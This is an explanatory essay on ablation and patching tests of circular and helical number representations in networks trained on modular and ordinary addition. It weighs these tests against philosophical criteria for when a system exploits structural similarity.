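# Ablation tests of exploited structural similarity in networks that do arithmetic

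## Networks that add on circles, and ways of intervening on them

In ablation tests of exploited structural similarity, researchers remove or alter part of a neural network's internal coding of numbers and then measure how well the network still adds. The results bear on a question in the philosophy of representation, namely whether a system succeeds because its inner states resemble what they stand for or whether the resemblance plays no part in its success.

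The structural similarity itself is not much in doubt. Small networks trained on modular addition, a kind of clock arithmetic, place the numbers around circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier works for this and treats it as a robust regularity. Some language models place numbers on a helix. Removing this structure lowers accuracy, but researchers disagree about what the drop shows. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, count it as part of the evidence that language models add using the helix. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, caution that overwriting an internal value deletes information but also feeds the rest of the network a value that may be misleading, or unlike any that occurred in training, and this alone can lower performance. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) raises a different doubt.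 Periodic patterns appear in the number representations of very different language models, and even in classical word embeddings, so their presence may not mean that a model has learned a numerical structure it can use.

A vehicle is a state that represents something, here a pattern of weights or activations. Its target is what it is supposed to represent, here the numbers and their relations under addition. A structural similarity is a mapping from vehicle states to target items under which relations among the states match relations among the items. The similarity is exploited if the system's success causally depends on it. The philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski propose a causal test for exploitation, in which changes in the degree of similarity must bring systematic changes in success.

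### Modular addition and the Fourier basis

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and we subtract 7 from any sum of 7 or more, so 5 + 4 becomes 2. The numbers 0 to p − 1 are called the residues modulo p. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113 in its main experiment, which makes 113 × 113 possible questions. Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't encode that 4 is next to 5, and any ordering in the network must come from training.

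Networks trained on this task often show grokking. They first answer the training questions correctly while failing on unseen ones, and much later in training they answer the unseen questions correctly too. The late improvement interests researchers because it suggests that the networks now add by a general method instead of relying on memorized answers.

The tool for finding the circles is the discrete Fourier transform. Take any list of p values f(0), …, f(p − 1), one for each residue, with p odd. The list equals its mean plus a sum of waves,

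αₖ cos(2πka/p) + βₖ sin(2πka/p), for k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2,

and the transform is the calculation that finds the coefficients αₖ and βₖ. The frequency k counts how many full cycles the wave completes as a runs through the residues, and p/k is its period. Higher frequencies add nothing, because at whole numbers the cosine wave of frequency p − k coincides with that of frequency k and the sine wave differs only in sign. Modulo 7 there are three frequencies, and modulo 113 there are 56. The mean and the waves together have exactly p coefficients, so the transform loses no information. It only describes the list in another basis.

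The first layer of a network turns each number into a vector, its embedding. Each coordinate of the embedding takes p values, one for each number, and the analyst can apply the Fourier transform to every coordinate. If nearly all the weight falls on a few frequencies, the embedding consists almost entirely of circles, one for each of those frequencies. The key frequencies are the few that the trained network uses to compute its answer.

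### From numbers to angles

At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)), which lies on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. If p = 7 and k = 1, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360°/7, about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2, and 2 is 5 + 4 modulo 7. If k = 3, the numbers are in a different order around the circle, but adding the angles still gives the right answer. The number 5 is now at 51.4° and 4 is at 257.1°, and their sum is 308.6°, the new angle of 2.

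The reason is that dropping a multiple of p from the sum only drops whole turns from the angle. Write R(a) for a rotation through the angle of a. Then

R(a + b mod p) = R(a) R(b),

where the right-hand side means one rotation followed by the other. A map with this property is a homomorphism: combining two items and then mapping the result gives the same outcome as mapping the items and then combining their images. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, define it as a map that preserves group structure, and they write the rotations as two-by-two matrices of sines and cosines.

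This homomorphism is the structural similarity at issue, and a ring of points alone does not guarantee it. If the seven numbers were in random order around the circle, they would still form a ring, but in most such arrangements adding the angles of 5 and 4 would not give the angle of 2. When p is prime, the map at any frequency from 1 to p − 1 also gives each number its own point on the circle, so one circle is in principle enough to identify the answer.

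### The Clock algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name Clock to a procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described as Fourier multiplication. They illustrate it with a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. The hours on a clock face are 30° apart, so adding the angles for 10 and 3 gives the angle for 1. A network has to add the angles using sines and cosines. Below, w stands for 2πk/p.

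1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each key frequency k.
2. Later layers combine these by the angle-addition identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). It adds these up over the key frequencies, so that the score of c is the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and the candidate with the highest score is the answer.

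The second step is the hard one for a network because it requires multiplying quantities that depend on different inputs. The third step requires only a weighted sum in the output layer, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c.

At the correct c every cosine equals 1, its maximum. A single frequency would therefore pick the right answer, but only by a small margin, because modulo 113 some wrong candidate always scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, whatever the frequency. Nanda and colleagues show how a second frequency helps. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so its total is close to 0, compared with 2 for the correct answer. A candidate off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies, so clearly separating it from the correct answer takes a third. With several frequencies, the waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

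A circular embedding does not determine which algorithm the network uses to add. Zhong and colleagues describe the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, as the Clock algorithm does. Its score at each frequency is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor makes the score weak when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) accept the circular embeddings but argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally in trained networks. Since both algorithms need the circle, damage from removing it cannot show which one the network uses.

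### The generalized helix

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a circle alone cannot represent it. For language models Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a generalized helix, one linear term together with several circles of different periods:

helix(a) = C · B(a)ᵀ, with B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₘ), sin(2πa/Tₘ)].

Here B(a) is a list of functions of the number a, the T's are the periods, and C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that places those functions along directions in the model's activations. With a single period, the formula gives a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine functions in all. Each period corresponds to a different feature of a number written in base 10.

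| Period | Turn from a to a + 1 | What the angle tracks | Numbers in the same place as 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | odd or even | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | remainder after division by 5 | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 36° | units digit | 7, 17, 27, … |
| 100 | 3.6° | last two digits | 147, 247, … |

The period-2 "circle" is two points, because sin(πa) is zero at every whole number a. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), which uses a similar basis for single digits, writes this component as (−1)ⁿ.

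In principle the period-100 angle already fixes the other three, since the last two digits determine the units digit, the remainder and the parity. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a small error would confuse them. The short periods separate neighbours widely but don't indicate size. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) distinguish classification, in which short periods narrow the answer down modulo 2, 5 or 10, from approximation, in which long periods locate it roughly. The linear term is needed because two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, and sums such as 50 and 150 differ only in their linear coordinate.

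The helix keeps the circle's useful property that adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. For 47 + 38, the period-10 angles are 252° and 288°. They add up to a full turn plus 180°, which is the angle for the units digit 5. The linear coordinates add up to 85.

### Measures of performance

These networks output a score, called a logit, for every candidate answer. Zhong and colleagues describe logits as unnormalized log-probabilities, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer has the highest logit. Loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that spread its probability evenly over 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. Loss is the finer measure because it can rise a good deal while accuracy stays at 100%.

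Most of the networks are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. For each token, a transformer keeps a running total of vectors called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their outputs to the residual stream.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component of a network by replacing its value. The component may be a neuron, a whole layer, a direction in the activations or a single frequency. Zero ablation replaces the value with 0, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input drawn at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

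On an ideal circle, the points for all the residues average to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both move every number to the centre, which has no angle. Resample ablation moves the number to a valid point on the circle, usually the wrong one. Real activations may not average to zero, in which case zero and mean ablation also differ from each other.

### Patching and interchange

Activation patching means running a network on one input while inserting an activation taken from, or fitted to, another input. Kantamneni and Tegmark run the network on a "corrupted" problem a′ + b and insert the activation for a from the "clean" problem a + b. They measure the logit difference, which is how much the logit of the clean answer rises. They also insert the helix's approximation to that activation to test whether the fitted curve preserves the information the network uses.

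An interchange intervention is activation patching guided by a hypothesis about what the inserted activation represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. To test the hypothesis that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a certain location, the experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location and inserts it during a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis therefore predicts a specific output, whereas in an ablation test it predicts only that performance will suffer.

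The relevant information may be spread across many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that combine neurons. The method rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps change the output as the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. A causal subspace is a small set of directions, found by this kind of optimization, in which swapping values between two inputs swaps the answer. The search selects directions for their effect on the output, not for circular structure,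 so the shape that the numbers form in the subspace needs a separate check.

If a network represents numbers on a circle, an experimenter can also change the angle directly. In phase steering, the experimenter moves an activation along the circle to the angle of a chosen number and checks whether the answer changes to match. In a network that adds modulo 7 with k = 1, rotating the activation for 4 by two steps (about 103°) moves it to the position of 6. If the later layers use the angle, the network should then treat 4 + 5 as 6 + 5 and answer 4 instead of 2.

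## What the causal-relevance criterion requires

If any relation may count, some relation-preserving mapping exists between any two collections of the same size, so a mapping from activations to numbers does not by itself make the activations a representation. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, hold that a state is an S-representation only if the system's success depends on the structural similarity. They begin with ordinary maps. We can explain why a traveller arrived or got lost by how accurate her map was. They take such explanations to be literally causal and extend them to states inside a brain or a machine, even though nobody reads those states.

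Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, lists four features of ordinary maps that philosophers look for in map-like representations. A map resembles its territory, its user can exploit the resemblance, the map works without any causal link to the territory, and its user can discover that it is wrong. The causal test concerns the second feature, exploitability.

### Similarity and success as variables

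A traveller succeeds by arriving, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski tie the success of a state inside a mechanism to the mechanism's function. The heart both pumps blood and makes sounds, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how it contributes to circulation. An internal map likewise gets its function from its role in a mechanism with some capacity, such as navigation, and success is how well the mechanism exercises that capacity.

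Let X be the degree of structural similarity between vehicle and target, from no similarity to complete sameness of structure, and let Y be the degree of success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept any sound scientific measure of Y, such as how often an animal reaches a given level of performance.

To say what it means for X to cause Y, they use the work of the philosopher of science James Woodward. His is a manipulability theory of causation, on which causes are, roughly, the things one can change in order to change something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an earlier version, by Menzies and Price, that gave free human action a central role. Woodward relies instead on the idea of an intervention, which can be any suitable change in X, whether or not a person makes it. In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's version, his condition (M) comes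 to this:

(M) X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, a single intervention that changed X and no other variable would also change Y.

"No other variable" must still allow the effects of X to change, since Y has to change. It excludes changes that reach Y in some other way, and Woodward makes this precise with two restrictions. An intervention on X must not affect Y by any causal route that bypasses X. It also must not be correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the route from X to Y. If researchers delete a circle from a network's activations and in the same step weaken everything else the later layers receive, they break the first restriction, because the weakening is a second route to lower accuracy. If they then compare the edited network with an intact one that trained for longer, they break the second, because the edit is correlated with shorter training.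 Real ablations may break these restrictions in less obvious ways.

(M) alone is a weak condition. One proper intervention that changes success in one set of circumstances satisfies it, so a single clean ablation followed by a fall in accuracy would be enough. Under Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's own, stronger thesis, interventions on X should change Y systematically, so that success rises and falls with similarity.

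### The rat's map

Their main illustration is the hippocampus, a brain region whose place cells are neurons that fire when a rat is in particular places. Place cells for nearby locations tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the pattern of distances in the rat's surroundings, even though cells next to each other in the brain need not stand for neighbouring places. Experimenters test navigation by having rats look for food in a maze without reliable external landmarks. Rats can store separate maps for separate mazes.

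Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe a thought experiment on a rat in a maze that it already knows. The experimenter alters the pattern of joint activity by a measured amount so that it fits the maze less well. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should become worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. They add that the intervention should affect performance only insofar as it changes the similarity. They therefore expect much more evidence than the fact that a rat gets lost after losing its hippocampus.

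They expect greater similarity to increase success only within a range. Beyond some level, more similarity may not help and may even reduce success. Useful maps omit and even distort details, because a map that copied every detail would be too complicated to use. A very detailed internal model takes more time and computation, and it can also overfit by capturing accidents of past experience, so that it predicts new cases badly.

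### Five requirements

The account yields five requirements for interventions on a network.

1. Graded loss: lowering the degree of similarity lowers success, roughly in proportion.
2. Gain: raising the degree of similarity raises success, within the range where the dependence holds.
3. Isolation: the change in success comes about only through the change in similarity.
4. Stability: the dependence survives changes in the target.
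5. Relational dependence: success depends on relations among the states, and not only on each state's own link to its item.

Graded loss can reasonably be read as requiring only that success fall steadily as similarity falls. "In proportion" means little until both variables have a scale, and accuracy, for one, cannot go above 100% and seldom stays below chance. The looser reading also fits the general thesis, in which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski ask only for systematic change. Comparing an intact network with one that has no circle gives only two data points, which are too few to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden collapse.

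It is harder to test whether greater similarity improves performance in a network that already answers every question correctly. Its accuracy cannot rise, although its loss may still fall. Restoring a circle that the experimenter has just removed only repeats the same comparison in reverse. The experimenter could learn more by making an imperfect circle more regular in a partly trained network, or by moving the points in a trained network closer to their ideal angles. If this brings no benefit, a defender can reply that the network had already reached the level beyond which similarity stops helping. That reply is convincing only if there is an independent reason to place the limit there.

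The stability requirement comes from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's answer to the objection that only the vehicle is causally relevant. The same change to a rat's map may hurt the rat in one maze and help it in another, so success is stably related to the fit between map and maze, not to the vehicle's structure by itself. An experimenter can't rearrange numbers like a maze, but can change what the network's symbols stand for. Suppose a network adds modulo 7, and we swap its vectors for the input symbols 4 and 6. Asked for 4 + 5, it now adds 6 and 5 and wrongly answers 4 instead of 2. Now suppose the input symbol 4 means six and the input symbol 6 means four, while answers stay in the old notation. The altered network is then right about 4 + 5 and the original one is wrong. If success depends on similarity, the ranking of the two networks should reverse in this way whenever the target changes.

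Relational dependence separates S-representations from detectors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2024) applies the requirement to a cricket that hears hunting bats. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear fires 50 times as fast when ultrasound is present as when it is absent. If an experimenter changed the factor to 100 but kept each state equally reliable as a sign, the relation between the states would change, but the cricket should escape just as often. Artiga makes a similar point about a light-sensitive cell with many levels of activity. One can describe what the cell does as a list that pairs each level with a light intensity and an effect, and one could rearrange the levels in any way that preserved every pairing.

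An ordinary ablation does not separate these two kinds of dependence. Moving all the numbers to the centre of the circle destroys the relations among them but also makes them indistinguishable, so a system that used the points only as labels would fail too. A test of relational dependence has to disturb the relations while keeping each number recognizable.

### Endogenous control

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add a separate condition about how the system uses the representation. They compare two people crossing a city. One knows the route and responds to landmarks, for example by turning left at the church. The other is new to the city and follows a satellite navigation system. The surroundings control the first person's choices, whereas what happens inside the navigation system largely controls the second person's. A detector works like the first person because its state follows the condition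 it detects. An S-representation gives the system an internal (endogenous) source of control, and the system can change its state in ways the target does not dictate.

Off-line use is the clearest case of endogenous control. A resting rat's place cells can fire in sequences that match routes it might take. The rat presumably uses these sequences to plan, and the plan works to the extent that the sequence resembles the route. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not require off-line use. They allow that a system may consult an internal model while it acts, and may also need detectors to correct the model's errors. Endogenous control is not sufficient, because the system must also exploit similarity.

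Whether networks that add meet this condition is debatable. In the Clock algorithm, the later layers transform two angles into a third that no input supplies, so the network does more than register what is present. However, the two input numbers determine everything that follows, and the network does nothing until someone gives it a problem. Accuracy after ablation does not help decide the matter, because it would fall whether the removed state was part of an internal simulation or a chain of reactions.

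### Shea's account of exploitation

Nicholas Shea, another philosopher of representation, looks inside the system. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he observes that systems often make no use of a clear structural match between their representations and the world. An isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping that preserves structure, can help fix what a state represents only if the system uses it. In later work he requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter for the system's tasks. The match must also help explain, through the algorithm the vehicles carry out, how the system succeeds.

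In the rat's case, the relation among the vehicles is joint activity. Hippocampal processing depends on whether one place cell tends to activate another, not on where the cells lie in the tissue. The corresponding relation in the world is distance, which matters to an animal looking for a short route. "Systematically" means that the same relation is treated the same way wherever it occurs, so joint activity between any two place cells counts as one short step on the route.

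A visible match can fail this condition. In the primary visual cortex, cells that lie close together respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, so the cortex contains something like a picture of the scene. Artiga mentions the hypothesis that this layout merely shortens the connections between cells. If so, moving the cells without changing their inputs and outputs would not make vision worse. Order among signs can also go unused. Shea (2023) describes families of representations such as neurons whose firing rate rises with the number of objects, and honeybee dances in which more waggles signal more distant nectar. A bee that follows one dance does not compare it with others, and Shea concludes that bees do not exploit the match between the relations among dances and the relations among locations.

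Addition, unlike the bee's task, takes two numbers at once, so the relation that matters holds among three vehicles, two angles and their sum. A Clock network is sensitive to this relation in Shea's sense, because it turns 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 into the same total angle and treats them alike from then on. Another network could have the same circular embedding but use its later layers to store a table with a separate answer for every pair of positions seen in training. Removing the circle would ruin this network's accuracy too, because it depends on the positions, even though it makes no use of how the angles add up. The two networks would differ on pairs that were absent from training, for which the table has no entry. After grokking, networks do answer unseen questions correctly, and this is better evidence of sensitivity to the relation than any fall in accuracy after the circle is removed.

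Shea proposes a test much like Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's, in which one identifies the match that would most affect the system's chances of success if it became more or less exact. He treats the result as evidence about exploitation, not as its definition. Artiga combines the two proposals into a single test, but his discussion of bees shows why evidence and definition should be kept separate. A bee that has learned to link yellow with nectar finds food reliably because that link reflects something lasting about the flowers. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, bees that learn to link pink with nectar do badly once the paint is gone. Success therefore rises and falls with the match between the learned link and the world. But associative learning probably needs no component that responds to the strength of the link, which Shea requires, so a system can pass the test without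 meeting his condition.

Artiga also doubts that exploitation is what makes a state a representation. He accepts that structural similarity can contribute causally to success, but he objects that simple detectors also rely on it in a broad sense. Other features, such as off-line use, may therefore explain why the convincing cases count as representations. If he is right, meeting all five requirements would establish that similarity matters to a network's arithmetic, but the claim that the network represents numbers would need a further argument.

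### X and Y in networks that add

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski wrote about minds and brains, so anyone applying their test to arithmetic networks has to choose the variables.

| | Small network, modular addition | Language model, ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Embedding vectors of the numbers, together with the output weights for the answers | Activations for number tokens in the residual stream |
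| Target | The residues 0 to p − 1 under addition modulo p | Whole numbers in some range under ordinary addition |
| Mapping | The point at angle 2πka/p, for each key frequency k, stands for a | The point helix(a) on the generalized helix stands for a |
| Matching relation | Angles add as residues do | Angles and linear coordinates add as numbers do |
| Success | Accuracy or loss over all p² questions | Accuracy or loss on a set of addition problems |

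The vehicle in the small network has to include the output weights. They assign an angle to each candidate answer, and the sum of two input angles leads to the correct answer only if it matches that answer's angle. The embedding alone could show whether the numbers form a neat circle, but not whether that circle fits the way the network uses it.

A system can also respond predictably without succeeding. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski distinguish changes in what a system does from changes in how well it does it. When activation patching raises the logit of the clean answer, the experimenter has controlled what the network does, but the network may now be doing worse on the question it was actually given. A logit difference is therefore useful evidence about the mechanism, but it measures Y only once the experimenter has specified which answer counts as correct.

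### Three measures of similarity

X needs a number as well, and there are at least three ways to supply one.

The most direct is to check whether the homomorphism holds. Let θ(a) be the angle at which the embedding places a at some key frequency, and φ(c) the angle that the output weights assign to the answer c. One can then define

H = average over all pairs (a, b) of cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − φ(a + b mod p)).

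If the angles always add correctly, H equals 1. If the angles of the p answers are spread evenly and the sums land at random, H is close to 0.

Another measure correlates the distance between each pair of number vectors with the distance between the numbers themselves. Modulo 7, the natural distance is the smallest number of steps around the ring, so 1 and 6 are two steps apart. An embedding scores higher on this measure when numbers that are close on the ring have vectors that are close together.

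The remaining measure is the share of variance at the key frequencies. Let αₖ and βₖ now be vectors of Fourier coefficients, with one entry for each coordinate of the embedding. The share is

S = (sum of |αₖ|² + |βₖ|² over the key frequencies) / (the same sum over all frequencies).

S equals 1 if the embedding varies only at the key frequencies and 0 if it does not vary at them at all.

These measures can give completely different results. When the numbers modulo 7 lie on a single perfect circle, the correlation between distances is 0.99 at frequency 1. At frequency 3 it is −0.35, because neighbouring numbers are 154° apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle. H equals 1 in both cases, provided that the output angles use the same frequency as the circle. The network can therefore add equally well with either circle, even though the distances between numbers are represented well in the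 first and poorly in the second.

Suppose the experimenter now rotates every input point of the frequency-1 circle by one step and leaves the output weights alone. The distances between the points do not change, and neither does S. But each sum now contains two extra steps, so every answer is off by two. For 5 + 4, the network answers 4 instead of 2. H falls from 1 to −0.22. Someone who measured similarity by distances or by S would have to report that success vanished while similarity stayed constant. If the experimenter then rotates the output angles by two steps, H returns to 1 and every answer is right again, although the input points are still in their new positions.

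S can also be perfect when the circle is useless. Deleting the sine half of the circle leaves only the cosine half, and all the remaining variance is still at the key frequency. But the seven points now lie on a line, and 3 and 4 fall on the same spot, so no later layer can distinguish 3 from 4.

For modular addition, the homomorphism is the strongest candidate for the relevant measure, because Shea requires that the worldly relation matter for the task, and an exact answer modulo 7 depends on how residues combine, not on which residues are neighbours. Ordinary addition in a language model may be different. Where the model estimates the rough size of an answer, numbers of similar size need similar activations, so a distance measure captures part of what the task requires. S is best understood as measuring how much of the relevant material is present.

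The choice matters especially for graded ablations, because shrinking a circle is an obvious way to weaken it by degrees. Suppose a Clock network adds modulo 7 at one frequency, and its embedding has as much variance in unused directions as in the full circle. The experimenter shrinks the circle for both inputs to a radius r. Since the network multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, its scores shrink by a factor of r². If the scores are 10r² · cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), the results are as follows.

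| Radius r | H | S | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 6% | 100% | 1.42 |
| 0 | undefined | 0% | 14% (chance) | 1.95 |

With S and loss as the two variables, success declines gradually as similarity declines. With S and accuracy, similarity can fall from 50% to 6% without any effect, and then performance collapses. With H and accuracy, neither variable changes until the circle disappears. With H and loss, success declines while similarity stays constant, so something other than similarity is responsible. The last description is the most accurate, since shrinking a circle weakens the signal but leaves every angle unchanged. A smooth rise in loss as a circle shrinks is therefore not evidence of graded dependence on similarity.

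One can lower H gradually by shifting each number's angle by a small random amount. In the same idealized network, with the circle at full size, random errors with a standard deviation of 10° reduce H to about 0.97 for sums of two different numbers, and about 93% of those sums are still correct. At 20° the values are 0.89 and 64%, and at 30° they are 0.76 and 46%. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expected this kind of steady decline in the rat. But a network that looked up its answers by the nearest stored positions would decline in much the same way, so this result would support graded loss but would not settle whether there is relational dependence.

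## Removing frequencies from grokked modular-addition networks

Researchers who ablate circles in modular-addition networks usually remove whole frequencies instead of shifting individual angles. The method began with Nanda and colleagues, who trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network grokked after about 10,000 epochs.

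The trained embedding has appreciable weight at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later layers make significant use of five of them, the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The sixth also arranges the numbers in a circle, but later layers make little use of it. So a circle in the embedding does not show that the network exploits it, even if the network uses other circles to add.

### Ablations at the neurons and at the output

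The output layer depends on the MLP neurons almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues tested the network with only these directions and then with everything except them. They also removed frequencies from the logits. To do this, they arranged the logits for all 12,769 questions in 113-by-113 grids indexed by a and b, one grid for each candidate answer. They applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which splits each grid into products of a wave in a and a wave in b, then set the terms at chosen frequencies to zero and transformed the grids back.

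| Site | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Intact network | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits | Remove any one key frequency | Significantly higher |
| Logits | Remove any one other frequency | No worse |
| Logits | Remove everything but the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| MLP activations | Keep only the ten key directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP activations | Remove the ten key directions | 5.27 |
| MLP neurons | Replace 433 of the 512 with fitted waves of one frequency each | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
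| MLP neurons | Keep only waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |

The loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess, probably because the leftover activity still favours some candidates over others regardless of which is right. This raises the average loss above 4.73 even if the activity favours the right candidate as often as any other.

The pattern held in four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies. Removing all of them from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

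We can learn little from the size of the damage alone. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, much more than after any of the frequency ablations. But any network of this design would fail without its attention heads, whether or not it used circles, because only the heads carry information about a and b to the position where the network gives its answer. The frequency results are informative because removing a few frequencies ruins performance, while removing all the others does not.

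### What an edit to the logits can test

The logit ablations change the output from which success Y is calculated but leave the embedded circles, the similarity X, unchanged. The network has already placed a and b on their circles and combined them before it produces its logits. A rise in loss after the edit therefore cannot show that the embedded circle caused the success. The edit also cannot take place during a single run, because the new logits for 5 + 4 depend on the old logits for every other question.

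It does show what the answers consist of. Suppose a network had memorized all 12,769 answers and gave the correct candidate a logit of M and every other candidate 0. The same logits can be written as a sum of waves:

(M/113) · [1 + 2 · sum over k = 1, …, 56 of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)].

When every frequency contributes equally to the output, removing five of them takes only 10/113, or about 9%, off the correct logit, and accuracy stays at 100%. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied behaves quite differently, so its frequencies do not contribute equally.

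By the same formula, the memorizing network would also pass a test that keeps a few frequencies and measures only accuracy. If we keep five of its frequencies, the correct candidate retains just 9% of its logit but still has the highest score, so accuracy is again 100%. The fall in loss that Nanda and colleagues observed is stronger evidence against memorization, because the memorizing network would lose most of its margin.

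Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations is closer to a real intervention, since it can be done during a run. It also affects the output weights, which are part of the vehicle, but it affects nearly all of them at once. The ten directions account for almost the whole map from neurons to logits, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of the map's size. Removing them therefore almost disconnects the output from the MLP, which would also make a network with any other algorithm fail.

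Keeping only waves in a + b is the most informative of these interventions about relations. It discards everything in the neurons' activity that distinguishes 50 + 40 from 60 + 30. The loss fell by 77%, so the output layer needs only the total angle. This agrees with Shea's requirement that processing be sensitive to the relation itself, but it does not rule out the Pizza algorithm, which also produces waves in a + b.

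### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned the logit ablations into two measures to track throughout training. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the final network's key frequencies. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and tested the network on its training questions. This removal should disrupt answers computed on the key circles but not memorized answers, which are spread over many frequencies.

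For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the ordinary training loss and the excluded loss both fell. The network was memorizing and did not yet use the key frequencies it would later depend on. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was relying more and more on the key frequencies to answer the training questions. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the last period, up to about pass 14,000, as training removed the memorized solution.

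The network's training accuracy was the same at the beginning and end of the middle period, but removing the same frequencies did much more damage at the end. The ablation therefore detected a change in how the network got its answers that accuracy could not show.

The curves are not a graded test of similarity, however, because the total size of the weights fell and the memorized solution weakened as the circles developed. Over training, the quality of the circles is therefore correlated with other causes of success, and Woodward's conditions on interventions rule out such a correlation. At any one point in training, the edit still affects only the logits.

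One further result comes closer to meeting the gain requirement. Restricting a partly trained network to the five key frequencies improved its accuracy before the network had generalized by itself, when accuracy still had room to rise. Nanda and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network can already generalize apart from some noise, which it removes later. On that interpretation, the edit uncovered an existing similarity but did not increase it.

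### Whether removing the other frequencies raises similarity

When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the finished network's logits, the loss fell by 70%. If we apply the variance share S to the logits, this edit also raises S to its maximum, so one could read the result as a case in which similarity and success rise together.

The edit lowers the loss but does not change the homomorphism measure H, because the embedded angles and the output angles stay the same. It improves the signal-to-noise ratio at the output. The gain is small in absolute terms, since accuracy was already essentially perfect. At such low losses, a 70% reduction means that the correct answer's logit lead over its nearest rivals, typically around 15, grows by about 1.2. If the leads are similar across questions, multiplying every logit by about 1.08 would reduce the loss by nearly as much, without making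 the logits resemble the numbers more closely.

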